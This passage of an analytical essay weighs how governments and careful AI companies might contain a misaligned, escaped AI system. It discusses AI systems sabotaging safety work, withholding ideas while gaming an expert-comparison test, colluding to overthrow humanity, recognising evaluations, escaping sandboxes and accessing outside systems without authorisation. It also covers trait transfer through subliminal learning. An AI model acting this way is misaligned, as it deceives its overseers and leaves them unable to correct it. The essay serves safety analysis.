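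The British government was at a similar stage. On October 12, the minister for AI said officials were taking "the first steps" toward a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could move faster and spread further than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government was also considering how organizations might report near misses, but hadn't settled the details.

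Britain had made more progress with hardening its systems. In two trials, its cyber experts used leading AI models to find and deal with 1,352 flaws in the software of 18 government departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work. Software flaws are easier to prepare for than a rogue AI because officials can count them and no one has to agree on what counts as an emergency.

China's general emergency framework divides the work into prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the authorities were extending this framework to advanced AI, but that concrete measures for prevention and warning were still in development in November 2025.

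The biggest gap is in coordination between countries. In December 2026 Microsoft was still recommending that each government name a contact for severe AI incidents, set up secure channels to the others, and take part in joint exercises. Without those, an official who found copies of the fifth company's system abroad might spend the first day finding the right person to contact.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson, another RAND researcher, gives governments a less alarming reason to prepare. He expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and closely connected. He argues that countries able to recover quickly could overtake ones that got advanced AI first but kept losing money to accidents. Preparing for accidents may be easier to fund than preparing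 for a rogue AI that might never appear, and a backup server or a practiced repair team would help in either case.

### What the defenders have on their side

A hunter could run openly in data centers with plenty of computing power, while the misaligned system would have to steal or rent it in small amounts and hide what it was doing. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits people place on the hunter, if an AI's ability depends on how much computing power it has. But some jobs don't benefit much from more computing power. For example, while extra copies of a defensive AI can read logs faster, they can't make a cloud provider in another country close an account.

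The owner of a suspicious server may hesitate to disconnect it because a false alarm would cost a day's business. If the four companies or a government promised to cover the losses from false alarms, the owner could disconnect the server first and investigate afterward. Disconnecting 1,000 servers to stop ten hostile copies would interrupt 990 others needlessly. Compensating their owners at $5,000 each would cost about $5 million, which is very little compared with the damage from letting the ten copies spread.

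Defenders also have staff who can walk into a building and unplug a cable. The misaligned system couldn't reverse that remotely, so it would have to persuade or pay somebody to plug the cable back in. People will also let defenders they trust into their networks, while the attacker has to break in or deceive someone. But defenders could lose that trust quickly, since an owner who has lost two days' work to false alarms may ignore the next warning.

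The misaligned system is faster than the defenders and doesn't have to ask permission. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop one training run on its own computers, even with a working alarm and staff who understood what they were seeing. If defenders needed that long for each of 1,000 owners, one team contacting them in turn would take more than three months. With 500 teams, they could finish in about five hours, so having many staff and AI systems can make up for slow owners if somebody has organized them beforehand.

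The system may also improve itself more slowly than people fear. A forum post, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, describes a hypothetical escaped AI that decides not to design a more capable successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its aims. The four careful companies in the invented case know how to align their systems, so they could keep improving them while the escaped one stayed much the same. They would lose this advantage if the escaped system stole their alignment method or read it in a published paper.

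The system's best remaining option might be to look for a place where the defenders have no arrangements. If every large cloud provider in 30 countries had agreed to disconnect suspicious machines within an hour, the agreement would seriously hinder the system almost everywhere. But the list of countries would probably be public, so the system would have good reason to rent its next servers in a country not on the list.

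## Whether the defending AI systems can be relied on

Even if every country joined such an agreement, the defenders would still rely on their own AI to sort alarms, write patches and search servers. The invented case assumes the four careful companies' systems are aligned. If one system isn't, the defenders have given their passwords to a system that might do poor work on purpose or help the fifth company's system.

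### A flaw in all of them at once

Having four careful companies looks like good insurance against a mistake by one. If each has an independent 10% chance of building a misaligned system without knowing it, the chance that all four have done so is

0.1⁴ = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Now suppose half of each company's 10% comes from a flaw they would all have, such as a training method that rewards models for hiding mistakes. All four systems are then misaligned at least 5% of the time, 500 times as often, and adding more careful companies would hardly help.

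Abram Demski thinks AI companies are prone to this kind of *correlated failure*. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, he argued that even if there were thousands of leading companies, they would train their systems with similar methods and data. He added that contaminated training data has already made one AI act like another.

Careful companies have another reason to resemble one another. If one of them finds a good alignment method, it should share the method with the other three, and they should use it. This makes each system more likely to be aligned, but all four systems will share any flaw in the method.

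A model can also pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that wasn't a plain list and trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl more than 60% of the time when asked for its favorite animal, up from 12% before training.

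The researchers also tested a worse trait, using a "teacher" model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. In one version, they trained "student" models on the teacher's lists of numbers, after removing numbers with ugly associations, such as 666. In another, they used its solutions to math problems. The students gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

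The traits passed reliably only if teacher and student shared a base model, meaning that both had started from the same weights. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano had no clear effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which apparently had the same starting point.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's parameters are the base model's plus a small change **t**. The student starts from the base model and takes one small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs. If the matrix *J* records how those outputs respond to small changes in the parameters, the outputs of teacher and student differ by about *J***t**. Reducing the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

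**s** = η*J*ᵀ*J***t**,

where η is a positive step size. Then

**s** · **t** = η‖*J***t**‖² ≥ 0,

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the data is about. If the student started somewhere else, the difference between the two models would no longer be just **t**, and the argument would fail. The proof covers only one small step, but the experiments suggest that the effect often survives longer training.

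The five companies in the hypothetical case each train their own system, so a hidden aim probably wouldn't spread between them in this way. It could spread if the fifth company had built its system from another company's leaked weights. The danger is greater inside a single company, which might use one version of its model to write training data for the next. Removing everything suspicious from that data wouldn't remove the hidden aim.

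A company might also use one version of its AI to monitor another. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical for one leading AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. A monitor from a different company would be less likely to share the agent's blind spots, though it might still have the kind of flaw Demski worries about.

Two AI systems that share a flaw, such as exaggerating how well they did a job, don't necessarily have the same goals, so the flaw alone doesn't make them allies. The shared flaw could even help the four companies, because they can study their own systems closely and might learn where the fifth company's system is weak.

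### Poor work that nobody notices

Carlsmith raises two related concerns about AI that does safety work. In *evaluation failure*, people can't judge the work well enough to get the AI to do it properly. In *differential sabotage*, a power-seeking AI deliberately does worse at safety work than at other jobs.

A defending AI system can fail without bad intentions. If developers reward it for plans that experts like, it may learn to write plans that appeal to them but don't work. A system that deliberately sabotaged the defense would be harder to suspect, because it could do excellent work for other users and hold back only on defense.

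How easily people could catch either problem depends on the job.

| Defensive job | How people can check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a software flaw | Test the program, try the old attack again | A new flaw hidden in the fix |
| Proving that code is correct | Let a computer check the proof | A requirement missing from the specification |
| Designing an air filter | Measure the air | A better design that the AI kept to itself |
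| Sorting security alarms | Plant known attacks among them | Real attacks unlike the planted ones |
| Planning for an outbreak | Ask experts, run an exercise | A gap that only a real outbreak would reveal |

Withheld ideas are especially hard to catch, because people have to notice that something is missing. Davidson's test is meant to reveal such gaps by comparing the AI's list of defensive projects with one from human experts. He hoped that training an AI not to withhold ideas might even remove the misalignment that led it to do so. But he doubted that the company in *AI 2027* would make the effort, and he wasn't sure how much it would help.

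A capable AI would probably expect the comparison. Suppose three ideas would each ruin its plans, and it leaves out all three. If the experts have an independent 30% chance of thinking of each idea, they will think of at least one 66% of the time. If the chance is only 5%, they will do so 14% of the time. A clever saboteur would therefore share anything people could think of themselves and withhold the rest. The test would still force it to hand over a lot of useful work, but not the ideas people most need an AI for.

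Even when the experts do find a missing idea, there may be an innocent explanation. Suppose an honest AI overlooks a given good idea 20% of the time, a saboteur always leaves out the dangerous ones, and the staff think there is a 5% chance of sabotage. One missing idea raises that to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 21%.

This evidence would justify an investigation, but it probably wouldn't persuade a chief executive to switch off the company's main product. Kokotajlo had the same worry about ambiguous evidence. If honest oversights were independent, three missing ideas would raise the probability to 87%, so the test would be worth repeating on many separate problems.

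The test also depends on the experts staying good at their jobs. Carlsmith warns that handing work to AI could weaken people's understanding even if the AI behaves as they intend. Biologists who had let an AI plan their outbreak defenses for two years might write a much worse list than they would have before.

The four companies could also compare their systems' lists. This would make it harder for a system to withhold an idea undetected, because another AI may think of things no human expert would. But at least one system has to be willing to reveal the idea, and a flaw shared by all four might make them all withhold it.

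### Whether misaligned systems would join forces

If several of the defending systems were misaligned, they might cooperate with the fifth company's system. Lukas Finnveden thinks that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. He suggested that a government could use different companies' AIs to run different military units, but noted that the AIs could still collude if all were misaligned.

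Davidson asked why AI systems would make a deal with one another rather than with people, since any one of them could expose the rest in return for a reward. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, GideonF, imagined three misaligned systems, one of which offers to use humanity's resources to defeat the other two in return for, say, 80% of the future's resources.

Suppose the three would otherwise split everything equally, and their takeover has a 60% chance of success. Each can then expect

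0.60 × 1/3 = 20%.

A system that only maximizes its expected share should prefer the 80% offer if it estimates a better than one in four chance of receiving that share.

The more AI systems a plot needs, the more chances there are for one to report it. If three systems each have an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 49%. If similar training makes them all decide the same way, the chance is only 20%. None of OpenAI's agents reported the others in the Hugging Face attack, though nobody had offered them a reward for doing so.

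Finnveden supports making such offers but doesn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thinks people probably wouldn't make a believable offer of a large share of all future resources, even if it would save them. Giving away that much would also be a serious loss. A few individuals could offer an AI a large bitcoin wallet, but without a government's help they would struggle to give it rights that nobody could later take away.

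Davidson was more hopeful because people can use courts and contracts, whereas systems plotting a takeover have to trust partners that are already breaking the law and lying. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win. A smaller share of resources might also be enough for an AI that values each extra unit less than the last. If it valued a share by its square root, it would prefer a guaranteed 10% to a 50% chance of a third. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would choose the gamble.

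Finnveden replied that the AIs might not need to trust one another's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He also thought that people might fail to make a deal even when it is a good one, but that developers would keep making the AIs smarter until the AIs stopped making that kind of mistake.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, objected that people can't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that the deal is genuine. He argued that the superintelligence would betray people once they stopped being useful to it. They could ask it for tools to verify its promises, but he expected it to sabotage those tools. Even a mathematical proof might rely on an error in the proof-checking software or give people the wrong idea of what the tool does.

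This objection looks very strong against GideonF's deal, in which people help one misaligned system defeat the others and then have to trust the winner. It is weaker if the informer only supplies evidence and people use it to shut down every system involved, including the informer. People could still reward the informer, for instance by promising to run it again later under tight restrictions. Some of the evidence might be simple, such as records of a system trying to copy its weights to another company's servers.

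But people would have to tell a true accusation from a false one. Finnveden thinks they probably couldn't once the AIs were capable enough. Davidson admitted that plotters might choose only plans too complicated for another AI to explain to people, though this would leave them fewer plans.

Even one aligned system among the four careful companies' systems would help with this problem, because it could examine the accusations and the verification tools and would refuse to join the plot, whatever share of the future it was offered. People would still need to know which system to believe. And if one misaligned system could take over alone, it wouldn't need partners who might betray it. Carlsmith notes that people become more vulnerable as fewer AIs are needed to disempower them.

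### What developers can verify today

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AISI, states that "alignment is not solved" and that developers can't yet guarantee how their systems will behave. Even so, behavior in tests has improved a lot. In Anthropic's November 2026 results, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Mythos 5, released five months earlier, had done so in 39%.

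This is good evidence that Anthropic can greatly reduce a kind of misbehavior it knows about. It is much weaker evidence about the model's aims, because a model that respects limits and one that only avoids getting caught could both score 3.1%. A model might also use somebody else's password just to finish its job, so the score doesn't mean that the model is hostile 3.1% of the time. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models often leave their test environment when tempted, but misbehave far less once outside than earlier models did.

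Mythos 5.2 also seems good at suspecting when it is being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, or that considering the possibility changed its behavior.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no misbehavior. It can then be 95% confident that the true rate under those conditions is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only the other 40 are evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect one. From those 40, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

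Anthropic reviewed conversations with Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of them, up from 35% with Mythos 5.1. The forum user cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how large this effect is, or whether it makes the model behave better or worse. The complaint is fair, because without that estimate nobody can tell how far to adjust the 3.1%.

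A model could also be more dangerous if it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. A defensive system that mistook a real emergency for an exercise might do similar damage.

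Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for such cases and missed one of the four. It then searched roughly 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring about obvious break-ins, but Claude was helping to investigate Claude, so it might have missed misbehavior that it was inclined to excuse.

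Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did, it thought it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Part of its case rests on experience with earlier Claude models, which would be misleading if those models had the same hidden flaw. Anthropic also acknowledged that its models might recognize when they were being tested more often than it believed.

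In September, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low," and in November it gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating but thinks such decisions ultimately rest on the company's general impression of the evidence.

Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, personally thinks oversight is currently decent. He says people can usually catch AIs that deliberately misbehave, and can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have planted in a model if the model is aware of the goal. But he warns that this may be the easy version of the problem, because more capable models will be better at evading oversight and will do work that is harder for people to understand. In AISI's tests since May, many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor have weakened, some faster than Taylor and his colleagues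 expected.

A "low" rating for models whose work people can mostly check doesn't justify letting a model hunt unsupervised for hostile copies on other people's computers. Until the four companies have much stronger evidence, they will have to accept the delays that worried Wei Dai.
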